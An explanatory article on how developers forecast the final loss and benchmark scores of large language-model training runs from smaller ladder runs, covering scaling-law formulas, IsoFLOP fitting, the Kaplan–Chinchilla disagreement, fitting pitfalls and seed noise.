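# Forecasting the final loss and benchmark scores of large training runs from small runs

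## What is being forecast, and why from small runs?

Companies that build the largest language models, which are programs that continue text, can seldom afford to train the same model twice. Before the large run, called the target run, developers train a series of much smaller models, called the ladder. They fit a curve to the results and use it to predict how the large model will perform. The curve is a scaling law, a formula that gives a model's performance from its size, its data or the amount of computation used to train it. OpenAI published forecasts of this kind for GPT-4 in 2023, and Meta did the same for Llama 3 in 2024. Developers forecast both how well the model predicts text, measured by its loss, and how well it scores on widely quoted benchmarks.

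### Tokens, loss and compute

A language model is trained on a huge body of text by repeatedly predicting the next token. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Its 16.2 billion words of web text came to 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The model never names a single next token. It spreads probability over the whole vocabulary, and its loss depends on how much of that probability fell on the token that really came next:

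*L* = −(1/*T*) × Σ ln *p*(token *t*, given the tokens before it)

where *T* is the number of tokens in the test text. Lower is better. A model that spread its bets evenly over 50,257 tokens would have a loss of about 10.8. At a loss of 3 the right token typically gets a probability of about 5%. Some papers report perplexity instead, which is the number *e* raised to the loss. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, gave a perplexity of 20.5 on an older test collection, which is a loss of about 3.02.

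Developers measure loss on held-out text, which they keep out of the training data because a model can partly memorize what it has seen. The loss also depends on which text they hold out and how they split it into tokens. Kaplan and colleagues warn that, for this reason, some constants in their formulas have no fundamental meaning. A loss forecast therefore applies to one collection of text, and two developers' figures are rarely comparable.

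A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, which training nudges again and again to bring the loss down. Its training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOPs, that this takes. A rule of thumb gives the total:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each training token. As a token passes through the network, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition. A second pass then works backward through the network to find out how each parameter should change, and takes about twice as many operations, or about four per parameter. For GPT-3, Brown and colleagues multiply 6 by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens to get 3.14 × 10^23 FLOPs. This estimate leaves out the attention operation, which usually accounts for less than a tenth of the computation.

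Later runs are far larger. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOPs, nearly 70 times as many as GPT-3. It based the estimate on hardware and training time because OpenAI did not disclose the model's size or compute. Epoch lists 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs for the largest Llama 3.1 model and 4.6 × 10^26 for xAI's Grok-3.

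### Base models and benchmark scores

This next-token training is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model continues text, which is different from answering questions helpfully, and the product that the public uses has been through at least one more stage of training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a pretrained model that the company then tuned with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgments of answers to steer the model's behavior. Loss forecasts concern the base model because pretraining minimizes next-token loss, while the later stages are designed for other objectives.

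OpenAI found that the base and tuned versions of GPT-4 did equally well, on average, on multiple-choice exam questions. That may not carry over to newer "reasoning" models such as OpenAI's o1. Epoch AI left reasoning models out when it estimated the training compute of undisclosed models from their test scores, because compute and scores may be related differently for reasoning models.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, and the score is usually the share that the model gets right. Loss and benchmark scores tend to improve together. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss brought gains across a broad range of language tasks, but in their results the connection can be loose on any single test. On LAMBADA, where the task is to predict the last word of a passage, GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no worked examples in its prompt, 72.5% with one, and 86.4% with several. The score varied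 by 14 points depending on the prompt, although the model and its validation loss were the same each time. On the second of ANLI's three parts, where the possible answers are true, false and neither, GPT-3 scored 34%, compared with 33% for guessing.

A method's success at forecasting loss is weak evidence that it can forecast benchmark scores. Loss is an average over many tokens, each contributing a little, while a benchmark score counts only whether answers were right under the conditions the tester chose.

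### Why forecast at all?

Developers forecast large training runs from small ones mostly because large runs are so expensive. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* puts the cost of training the most advanced models at hundreds of millions of dollars, with spending on large-scale models growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. Engineers normally get a system to work by trying different settings and checking the results, but they can't do that at 10^25 FLOPs. OpenAI says it built methods that behave predictably across scales mainly because extensive tuning isn't feasible for a model like GPT-4. Mistakes were hard to undo even at GPT-3's scale. Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from the training data, but a bug in their filter let some through, and by the time they knew, retraining would have been too expensive.

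Small runs use much less compute than the large runs they are used to forecast. Brown and colleagues trained seven smaller versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 13 billion parameters, each on the same 300 billion tokens. By their figures, the seven together used about 14% as much compute as the full model. Without the two largest, the total would have been 3%, but a forecast of the full model would have had to extrapolate further. The extrapolation ratio measures that distance as the target run's compute divided by that of the largest run in the fit. With the 13-billion-parameter model as the largest run, the ratio for GPT-3 is about 14. With the 2.7-billion-parameter model, it is 66.

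Engineers can also check the real run against the forecast. If the loss is well above the predicted curve, something may be wrong with the run, or the extrapolation may be wrong. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) recommend this use in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*. When their own language models began to drift off the curve on larger training sets, they looked more closely at the training settings, and larger batches and higher learning rates (bigger steps in each adjustment) usually closed much of the gap. Engineers can make this check before the run ends. Choshen, Zhang and Andreas (2025) found in *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* that a run's final loss can generally be estimated from about a third of the way through.

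Forecasts also matter for safety. OpenAI argues that having some idea of a model's capabilities before training can improve decisions about alignment, safety and deployment, since a developer that expects a dangerous ability has time to prepare for it. Regulators face a similar problem. Epoch AI notes that the European Union's AI Act uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOPs to pick out models that pose "systemic risks". A developer can calculate compute in advance, but the law is meant to address what the model will be able to do. Predicting that requires a forecast of capabilities, which is harder to make than a forecast of loss.

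### What counts as a forecast

A forecaster must leave the target run out of the fit, fix the prediction before the outcome is known, and report the error afterwards, whether it is large or small. Fitting a curve to finished runs is a weaker test, because a formula with several free constants will usually pass close to points that its author has already seen.

Choshen and colleagues illustrate the first condition. They gathered the published losses of 485 models and estimated more than 1,000 scaling laws. For each family of models, they fitted a formula to all but the models with the most parameters, then measured its percentage error in predicting the losses of those largest models. The best error they typically got was about 4%. There isn't much room to do better, because two models that differ only in their random starting point can differ in loss by up to 3.5%.

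Whether a 4% error is good depends on how fast loss falls as compute grows, and it falls slowly. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss follows a power law in compute, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, about 0.89 in their fit. Since ten times the compute lowers loss by only 11%, a 4% error is equivalent to misjudging the compute by a factor of more than two. A forecast can also be compared with a simple baseline, which assumes that the large model will do no better than the best small one. The baseline's error averages 18% in the collection that Choshen and colleagues assembled, so a forecast that misses by 10% is better than the baseline, but not by a lot.

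However, all of these tests were done after the large models had been trained and their losses made public. Someone who already knows the final loss can try a second formula, or leave out a small run that doesn't fit, and keep the version that comes closest, even without intending to deceive. Fixing the forecast in advance prevents this. OpenAI writes that it predicted GPT-4's loss shortly after the run began, without using partial results. If a forecast is preregistered, meaning recorded publicly or verifiably before the outcome is known, readers don't have to take such statements on trust.

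### Forecasts before GPT-4

The practice is older than language models. *Learning Curves* (Cortes, Jackel and colleagues, 1993) describes how a team at AT&T Bell Laboratories decided whether to spend three weeks training a new network for reading handwritten digits on the full set of 60,000 examples. From runs on up to 12,000 examples, the team predicted that the new network's error at five times the data would be less than half that of the older network. They then did the full training and found good agreement with the prediction. The paper also explains that comparing candidates at one small size is not enough, because the curves can cross and the design that is better at 10,000 examples may be worse at 50,000.

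Hestness and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, looked for such curves much more widely, using roughly 50 years of processor time. They found power laws in machine translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition, over training sets spanning two to three orders of magnitude in size. They mostly fitted curves to finished runs rather than forecasting runs they had held back.

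In *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales*, Rosenfeld, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019) fitted a joint formula in model size and data size to networks with at most a sixteenth of the full parameters and an eighth of the full data. They then used it to predict the results of larger runs they had held out, the largest of which used about 128 times the compute of the largest fitted run. The average error was 4.5% on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, and 0.5% on a language-modeling test. These averages make the method look somewhat more accurate than it was, because overestimates and underestimates cancel. The spread around them was 4.7% and 1.7%, respectively. The full-size language model had only 41 million parameters.

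Kaplan and colleagues brought the method to the kind of model in use today. They trained networks with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters (not counting the tables that turn tokens into numbers) and fitted power laws for loss against model size, data and compute. They saw no sign of the trends flattening at the upper end, though they noted that this must happen eventually. Their advice on how to divide a compute budget between a bigger model and more data was later replaced, but their fitted curves gave OpenAI predictions to test.

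Within months, Brown and colleagues tested the compute trend by extending it two more orders of magnitude with GPT-3, and observed "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". By the conditions above this is close to a real forecast, because the power law was already published and the large model had no part in the original fit. But the departure was judged from a graph, not given as a number, and at GPT-3's scale a gap too small to notice on a graph could still correspond to a lot of compute.

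The next large model compared this way was *Gopher*, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) plots its loss on several collections of text against the trend from smaller models in the same family. From 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters, the points lie roughly on a straight line, as a power law requires. *Gopher*, about 40 times larger than the largest of these, falls noticeably off the line. The trend seems to hold on one collection, PG-19, but is far off on many others, most of all a set of summaries. The paper suggests that either *Gopher* had too little training for its size or the power law stops holding at that scale, but a single large run cannot show which.

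## How is a final loss extrapolated from small runs?

Once the ladder is trained, a developer finds the lowest loss at each of several compute budgets, fits a curve to those losses, and reads off the curve's value at the target run's budget. Fitting the curve takes almost no compute compared with the training, but many forecasts go wrong at this step because small runs give little information about where the curve will level off.

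### Choosing and training the ladder

The models in a ladder usually grow by a roughly constant factor from one size to the next. This spaces them evenly on a logarithmic scale, where power laws are straight lines. In *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026) trained models of six sizes, from 48 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on up to 300 billion tokens. They measured every loss on the same 838 million held-out tokens, and left the largest size out of the fit to test the extrapolation on it.

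Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted a scaling law to much smaller models, with 4 to 34 million parameters, and tested it on one with 268 million. They got an accurate law only after trying 256 combinations of training settings at each size, and with four combinations they could see no law at all. They still advise caution about extrapolating loss from models this small, because small errors compound as the law is extended to larger models.

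### Equal-compute curves

A developer can use the same compute to train a small model on a lot of text or a larger model on less. Since compute is about 6 × parameters × tokens, 10^20 FLOPs is enough to train a 100-million-parameter model on 167 billion tokens, a 1-billion-parameter model on 17 billion, or a 10-billion-parameter model on 1.7 billion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) fitted a formula to a large set of DeepMind's runs, which predicts losses of about 2.78, 2.55 and 2.86 for these three models. The first is too small to make good use of so much text, and the third is trained on too little text for its size.

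On a graph of loss against model size, models trained with the same compute budget form a U-shaped curve, called an IsoFLOP curve. The compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for that budget and is at the bottom of the U. Near this point, the curve is close to a parabola if model size is on a logarithmic axis. A developer therefore trains several sizes of model at each budget, fits a parabola to their losses and finds its lowest point. In the example, this point is at about 850 million parameters and 20 billion tokens. To estimate the best model size for a larger budget, the developer plots the best sizes against their budgets on logarithmic axes, fits a straight line and extends it.

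Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind introduced this procedure in 2022. They concluded from more than 400 runs that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla on about 20 tokens per parameter.

The parabola is only an approximation, because the two sides of the U generally rise at different rates. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, showed that fitting a parabola gives a slightly wrong answer even on artificial data with no noise. When they sampled model sizes from a sixteenth to sixteen times the optimum, the extrapolated law underestimated the optimal number of tokens by 5%. When the sizes were within a factor of two of the optimum, the error was 0.3%.

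Developers also don't know the optimum in advance, so the sizes they try in real ladders often lie mostly to one side of it. Czech and colleagues refitted the data points from a graph in Meta's Llama 3 paper. The parabola method gave an optimal token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the loss formula did. The researchers estimate that following the parabola method wastes 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $412,000 to $2.9 million. When they removed the off-center points and the curves with hardly any bend, the two methods nearly agreed.

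This kind of mistake adds limited error to a loss forecast, because the bottom of the U is fairly flat. In the 10^20 example, a model half or twice the optimal size has a loss about 0.02 higher, equivalent to training with about a sixth less compute.

### From the best small models to the target

The developer now has the lowest loss at each budget and fits a curve to these points:

*L*(*C*) = *aC*^*b* + *c*

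Here *C* is compute and *a*, *b* and *c* are constants. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks toward zero as compute grows. The loss therefore approaches *c*, the irreducible loss, which no amount of compute is expected to remove. The loss must stay above zero because text is not fully predictable. Many words could follow "She opened the", so even a perfect model would have to spread its probability among them.

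An invented example shows how much the forecast depends on the constant term. In it, the true curve is *L* = 1.70 + 0.30 × *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is compute as a fraction of the target run's, so the target's loss is 2.00. The developer has two small runs, at a millionth and a ten-thousandth of the target's compute, with losses of about 2.299 and 2.175. The extrapolation ratio is 10,000.

If the developer leaves out the constant and draws a plain power law through the two points, every hundredfold increase in compute multiplies the predicted loss by about 0.9464. The target is two more hundredfold steps away, so the forecast is about 1.949, which is 2.6% too low. This small error in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute because the true curve is so flat near the target. On that curve, ten times the target's compute would only lower the loss from 2.00 to 1.967, and reaching 1.949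 would take about 42 times the target's compute.

| Forecast loss | Error in loss | Compute needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1.996 | 0.2% | 1.3 times the target run |
| 1.980 | 1% | 4 times |
| 1.949 | 2.6% | 42 times |

A forecast can be converted into compute by subtracting the irreducible loss, dividing by 0.30 and raising the result to the power −20 (−1/0.05). For the 1% error, this gives (0.28/0.30)^(−20), or about 4.

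A small percentage error in loss can therefore correspond to a large error in compute, because 1.70 of the 2.00 would remain however much compute was used. In this example, if a forecast is 4% too low, reaching the forecast loss would take nearly 500 times as much compute. Under Kaplan and colleagues' law, which has no constant, it would take a little over twice as much.

### Separating model size from data

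The other common formula treats model size and data separately:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

*N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the irreducible loss. The second term is the extra loss from the model's finite size, and the third is the extra loss from training on finite text. Researchers often call this the Chinchilla form, after the DeepMind model.

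The one-variable law follows from it. On an IsoFLOP curve, making the model 1% larger means using about 1% fewer tokens. The larger model lowers the second term and the missing tokens raise the third. The loss is lowest where the two effects cancel, which happens when *αA*/*N*^*α* = *βB*/*D*^*β*. Combining this condition with *C* = 6*ND* gives:

- best model size: *N* proportional to *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*))
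- best number of tokens: *D* proportional to *C*^(*α*/(*α*+*β*))
- lowest loss: *L* − *E* proportional to *C*^(−*αβ*/(*α*+*β*))

The last line is the one-variable law, with *c* = *E* and *b* = −*αβ*/(*α*+*β*). Besiroglu and colleagues estimated *α* at 0.348 and *β* at 0.366, which makes *b* about −0.18. Their exponent for model size is 0.51, so parameters and tokens grow at nearly the same rate.

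The one-variable law is enough if the developer will train the target compute-optimally and only wants to know its final loss. For production models, however, developers often train a smaller model on more text than is compute-optimal, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. A law fitted to compute-optimal runs would forecast too low a loss for such a model, so the developer needs the two-variable form. The two-variable form can also use every run in the ladder, including those far from the bottom of the U, but it has five constants to estimate instead of three.

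### How uncertain the constants are

A developer usually finds the five constants by numerical search. A program starts from a guess and adjusts the constants until the formula's losses match the measured ones as closely as possible. The search can go wrong unnoticed, as it did in the best-known scaling-law paper.

Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed 245 of DeepMind's runs from the positions and colors of the dots on a published graph, recovering each loss to within about 0.01. They dropped five outliers and refitted the two-variable form. They estimated an irreducible loss of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03, while DeepMind had published 1.69. DeepMind had also reported a range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the exponent that sets how fast the best model size grows with compute. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a range that narrow would require about 600,000 training runs, but DeepMind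 had probably made fewer than 500.

One of DeepMind's lead authors later explained that the program had averaged the errors over the runs instead of summing them, which made the values so small that the search stopped too early. The paper made things worse by rounding the fitted *β* from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a training set of 10^11 tokens.

The two sets of constants predict similar losses within the range of the data, but their predictions differ more outside it. For a 10-billion-parameter model trained on 200 billion tokens, DeepMind's unrounded constants give a loss of 2.11 and the refitted ones give 2.13, so a graph of the small runs would hardly have revealed a problem. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 16 trillion tokens, close to the largest Llama 3 model, the forecasts are 1.81 and 1.89, which are more than 4% apart.

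The corrected constants are uncertain too. Putting the five outliers back raises the estimated irreducible loss from 1.82 to 1.89. At 10^26 FLOPs, the refitted law is consistent with a best ratio anywhere from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

Czech and colleagues explain that the search is so delicate because the fit is far more sensitive to some changes in the constants than to others. On one set of artificial data, the rate at which the fit got worse differed by a factor of about 3.5 × 10^11 between the most and least sensitive directions, so *A* and *B* could change a good deal with almost no effect on the fit. They recommend searching only over *α* and *β*, because ordinary linear regression finds the best *E*, *A* and *B* exactly for any given pair. This makes the search far more reliable, but the result is still limited by the information in the small runs.

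Outsiders cannot check these details for most published laws. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025) surveyed 51 scaling-law papers and found that 28 describe how they fitted the curve and 19 share their analysis code. Most of the papers do not report any meaningful test of their law. The survey also found no agreement on how many orders of magnitude a law can be extrapolated.

Li and colleagues then refitted three collections of runs, changing one decision at a time. The results changed when they started the search for the best fit from different guesses or left out the largest models. When they kept only runs with at most 18 tokens per parameter, the optimal ratio predicted for large budgets was below 18, and when they kept only runs with at least 22, it was above 22. A developer who chooses small runs around an assumed ratio may therefore get a prediction that reflects that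 assumption.

### How many runs, and how large

Choshen and colleagues collected 485 published models, which provide the broadest evidence on ladder design. They call fitting to five models "a safe bet", even if all five are small. Models closer in size to the target generally give better forecasts, but the effect is not strong or consistent. In the Pythia family, a set of openly published models, forecasts were still usable for a model 34 times larger than the largest in the fit.

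An extra model can also make a forecast worse. The 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model was an outlier, and including it made the predictions less accurate. Leaving out each small model in turn and predicting it from the rest did not reveal the problem. Choshen and colleagues therefore suggest training more models of different sizes instead of using the same compute on one bigger model, so that no single bad run has much influence.

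They also recommend using the losses that developers record during each run as well as the final ones. This adds many data points without extra training, and in their collection it made forecasts considerably more accurate. They exclude losses from the start of a run, which are erratic. Dropping the first 10 billion tokens reduced errors for Pythia and for Meta's OPT models from more than 15% to between 4% and 10%. In refits by Li and colleagues, mid-run losses sometimes made the results more stable, but the benefit was unreliable. One possible reason is that developers lower the learning rate toward the end of a run, so a model halfway through a long run is not equivalent to one that has finished a short run.

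When only one small model is available, a developer can borrow some of the scaling law's constants from another model family. Choshen and colleagues used this method to predict the loss of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model from a 1-billion-parameter one, with an error of less than 1%. For OPT's 175-billion-parameter model, the error was 37% when they extrapolated from an 8.7-billion-parameter model and 15% when they extrapolated from a 30-billion-parameter one.

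The typical best error of 4% in this collection may be good enough for choosing between designs, which is the use Choshen and colleagues had in mind. They found no widely adopted design change motivated by a difference of less than 4%, and they argue that even forecasts with a 20% error can distinguish many of the options. The comparison may still come out right if both designs' forecasts are wrong in the same direction. An engineer needs much more accuracy to tell whether an expensive run is on track.

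### When the formula has the wrong shape

Better fitting doesn't help if the true curve has a different shape from the formula. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, identify three structural faults in the Chinchilla form:

- As the amount of text shrinks toward zero, the predicted loss rises without limit. A real model that has learned nothing does no worse than spreading its probability evenly over the vocabulary.
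- The formula always predicts that a larger model will do better, but a model that is very large for its data can memorize it and then do worse on new text.
- It has one number for data, so it cannot distinguish a billion new tokens from the same 100 million tokens read ten times.

Their replacement adds a term for overfitting, counts unique and repeated text separately, and keeps the loss between the irreducible loss and the loss of a model that has learned nothing. When fresh text is plentiful and the loss is close to the irreducible loss, the formula reduces to the Chinchilla form. They tested it by fitting to runs that used less compute and predicting roughly the tenth that used the most. On five published collections of language-model runs, the Chinchilla form's typical error in this test ranged from about 2% to 10%. The new formula had a lower error than any alternative in 16 of 18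 tests, including some on image and physics models and some that held out the largest data sets. All of these runs were already finished when the tests were done. The new formula also has eight constants, and a short ladder may not be enough to determine them.

Ajroldi and colleagues found another fault, in how the Chinchilla form adds up the effects of size and data. In their runs, extra text helped large models more than small ones, but the formula assumes the same benefit for both. They got better results from a form that raises the two terms to a joint power:

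*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + (*A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*)^*k*

The typical error on the held-out 1.7-billion-parameter model fell from 0.0174 to 0.0056. Under the fitted law, at a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, these errors correspond to differences of about 22% and 7% in compute. Both percentages are small, partly because the extrapolation covers only about one order of magnitude and partly because loss is still falling fairly quickly at that scale.

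Changing the formula also changed the estimated irreducible loss from 1.42 to 1.03 on the same runs and test text. The irreducible loss in a published scaling law is therefore best read as a constant that makes one formula fit one range of runs, and it is weak evidence about how predictable text is.

### Seed noise

Two runs with the same recipe end at slightly different losses, so even a perfect formula would not give a perfect forecast. A number called the seed determines each run's random starting parameters and, usually, the random order in which it reads its text. Ajroldi and colleagues trained a 50-million-parameter model with five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.0027 in loss. Very little of this came from the limited size of the test set. The spread was up to three times larger with higher learning rates or smaller batches. *Three-Phase Transformer* (2026) reports a similar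 spread for a 5.5-million-parameter model when only the starting parameters varied. Its perplexity over five seeds was 13.85 ± 0.046, a spread of about 0.003 in loss.

Both figures are about 0.1% of the loss, far below the maximum of 3.5% that Choshen and colleagues cite. In the worked example, a deviation of 0.0027 in the target run is equivalent to about 20% of its compute, and no forecast could predict it. The size of the noise in the biggest models is mostly unknown. *Signal and Noise* (2025) notes that retraining them with different seeds is too expensive, so it estimates noise from how much results fluctuate over the last checkpoints of a single run.

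Noise in the small runs causes larger errors, because extrapolation amplifies it. Suppose the developer in the worked example adds a third run, at a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute, where the true loss is about 2.233. With three exact losses, the developer can recover all three constants and forecast 2.00. If the third run's loss is 0.0027 too high, the fitted irreducible loss drops from 1.70 to about −0.02, which is impossible, and the forecast returns to 1.949, as if the fit had omitted that constant. If the third run's loss is 0.0027 too low, the forecast is 2.039.

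More runs over a wider range of compute reduce this amplification, but real ladders contain errors besides seed noise. Czech and colleagues simulated IsoFLOP experiments using noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to 0.05, to match the scatter they had measured in real ones.

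## What must stay the same between the small runs and the large one?

A curve fitted to the small runs applies to the large run only if they share a recipe, which is everything about a run except its scale, including the data, architecture and training settings. The best values of several settings change with size, so developers use the same rule at every size to choose each setting, rather than the same value. If the large run breaks the rule, or the rule suits some sizes better than others, the forecast will be inaccurate.

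### Settings that change with scale

The learning rate sets how far a model's parameters move at each training step in response to a batch of text. Larger models usually need a lower rate. DeepMind used a peak learning rate of 4 × 10^−5 for Gopher and 1 × 10^−4 for Chinchilla, which is a quarter of Gopher's size.

Poor settings distort the loss curve differently depending on which runs they hurt. If they hurt the small runs most, those runs' losses are too high, so loss appears to fall faster with scale than it does, and the forecast for the large run is too low. If the settings suit only the small runs, those runs show no sign of a problem, but the large run's loss ends up higher than forecast.

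In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024) trained models with 5 million to 901 million parameters. Two corrections to the training settings each lowered the loss by up to 0.5 at the smallest compute budgets, but made little difference at the largest. A power law with a constant term fitted the losses from the well-tuned runs and extrapolated well, but it extrapolated poorly from the runs with worse settings.

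Developers often find a rule for a setting by fitting a scaling law to the setting itself. Porian and colleagues tried many learning rates and batch sizes on models of up to 108 million parameters, fitted power laws to the best values, and checked those laws on larger models. This search took about a third more compute than one full set of ladder runs, although they later concluded that a search using a fourteenth as much compute would have given similar settings.

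The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that sets the peak learning rate from model size, number of training tokens and batch size. A second rule sets weight decay, which continually shrinks the parameters slightly during training. According to the report, the final base model performed as predicted, on a ladder of increasingly large runs that covered four orders of magnitude in compute. Another approach, maximal-update parametrization, rescales parts of the network so that the best settings for a narrow model stay close to the best settings for a wide one.

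These rules are extrapolations too, and they can be quite uncertain. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that the fitted rule depended strongly on the text used to measure loss and the formula chosen. For one batch size, the rule gave a peak learning rate of 5.1 × 10^−4, while another developer's published formula gave about 3.2 × 10^−4 after a rough adjustment for a different schedule. A plain power law may also be the wrong shape for very small models. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses a formula that levels off, because the best learning rate does not keep rising as models shrink.

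A batch size that suits a large model can be so big that a small model finishes its training in a few hundred steps, which is probably too few. A developer who reduces the batch also has to rescale other settings, as *Completed Hyperparameter Transfer across Modules, Width, Depth, Batch and Duration* (2025) explains. Porian and colleagues initially got poor results with small batches. Their results improved when they made the optimizer, the procedure that computes each adjustment to the model's weights, average over more of the previous steps.

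Most runs also begin with a warmup, during which the learning rate rises from zero to its peak. A warmup of fixed length can take up most of a short run but is only a small part of a long one. *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains* (2026) found that the best warmup length depends on the run's length, and that larger and smaller models behave similarly once the learning rate is adjusted for model size.

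### The Kaplan–Chinchilla disagreement

Settings like these contributed to the best-known error in the field. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.73, and the best number of training tokens as compute to the power 0.27. A developer who followed this advice with a thousand times more compute would make the model about 155 times as large but train it on only 6.5 times as much text. Developers trained several very large models, including GPT-3 and *Gopher*, on roughly 300 billion tokens each.

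Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, got a different answer, estimating the exponent for model size at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46 by three methods. At an exponent of 0.50, the best use of a thousand times more compute is to make both the model and its training text about 32 times larger. For the compute DeepMind spent on *Gopher*, the best model would have had between 40 and 70 billion parameters.

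They tested this by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, using about the same compute as Gopher. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a large collection of text from mixed sources. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. Chinchilla also took less compute to run.

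This was good evidence for the new advice, but not a clean experiment, because Chinchilla also had a different optimizer, a slightly different tokenizer and a somewhat different mix of text. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that it may have seen more of the test text, since it trained on over four times as much data, and they put more weight on benchmarks where this is less likely. They had only two comparable runs at this scale. At high compute, their best model sizes also curved slightly below a straight line, so even their law may recommend models that are too large.

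### Why the two laws differed

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate over a run, often along a cosine curve, and the loss drops further as they do so. Kaplan and colleagues used one long schedule for all their models and recorded losses partway through. A model stopped at 10 billion tokens in a schedule of about 130 billion still has almost its full learning rate, so its loss is higher than if the schedule had ended there, which makes short training look worse than it is.

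The reasoning about loss was correct but explained little of the disagreement about model size. Porian and colleagues reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs in total. The table gives the exponent for the best model size on two collections of web text.

| Setup | OpenWebText2 | RefinedWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan and colleagues | 0.86 | 0.84 |
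| Last layer's compute counted | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Warmup shortened for small models | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Optimizer settings tuned by size, no decay | 0.52 | 0.50 |

The exponent in the first row is higher than 0.73 because Kaplan and colleagues' uncorrected exponent was 0.88. They reduced it to 0.73 with a calculation meant to remove the effect of their large, fixed batch size.

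The biggest change came from counting the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Kaplan and colleagues left this layer out of their compute estimates. In Porian and colleagues' models, omitting it lowers the estimate by about 10% for the largest model and about 90% for the smallest. Because the error shrinks so much as models grow, it changes the slope of the fitted line.

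Warmup was the next largest factor. Kaplan and colleagues' warmup lasted 3,000 steps, or about 1.57 billion tokens. For many small models this was at least as long as the best training run, so they needed extra text to finish warmup. Porian and colleagues instead gave each model as many warmup tokens as it had parameters. Matching the learning rate decay to each run's length then moved the exponent by only 0.03. Tuning the learning rate, batch size and optimizer by model size closed most of the remaining gap, even without decay.

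The best model sizes from the uncorrected runs still lay almost exactly on a straight line, with an *R*² of at least 0.998 (1 is a perfect fit). A clean trend therefore doesn't show that the recipe is sound, because a fault that changes smoothly with size can also produce one.

Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion mostly by algebra. Kaplan and colleagues counted a model's parameters without its embeddings, the tables that turn tokens into numbers, because this made results from networks of different depths line up better. In a large model the tables are a negligible share of the total, but in a very small one they are most of it. Pearce and Song approximated the relation as

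total parameters = *n* + 47,491 × *n*^(1/3)

where *n* is the number of non-embedding parameters. At *n* = 1 billion, the tables add about 5%. At *n* = 1 million, they add 4.7 million parameters, so the total is nearly six times *n*.

For the smallest models, total size grows only as the cube root of *n*. In the Chinchilla form, the best model size grows as *C*^(*β*/(*α*+*β*)). The cube root replaces *α* with *α*/3, which raises the exponent from 0.51 to 0.76 with the constants Besiroglu and colleagues estimated. Pearce and Song simulated training curves over the range of sizes Kaplan and colleagues used and got 0.78 with the same constants and 0.74 with DeepMind's. They also trained five models with 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters and found an exponent of 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they left out the embeddings.

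Pearce and Song treat counting as the main cause of the gap and start from the corrected exponent of 0.73. Porian and colleagues start from the uncorrected exponent, and in their runs counting accounts for less than half of the gap. Their evidence on warmup and tuning is stronger because they used about a thousand times more compute. But they tuned their settings only for runs at 20 tokens per parameter. This might favor that ratio, although they argue that the effect is small. Both teams found that matching the decay to each run's length has little effect on the best model size.

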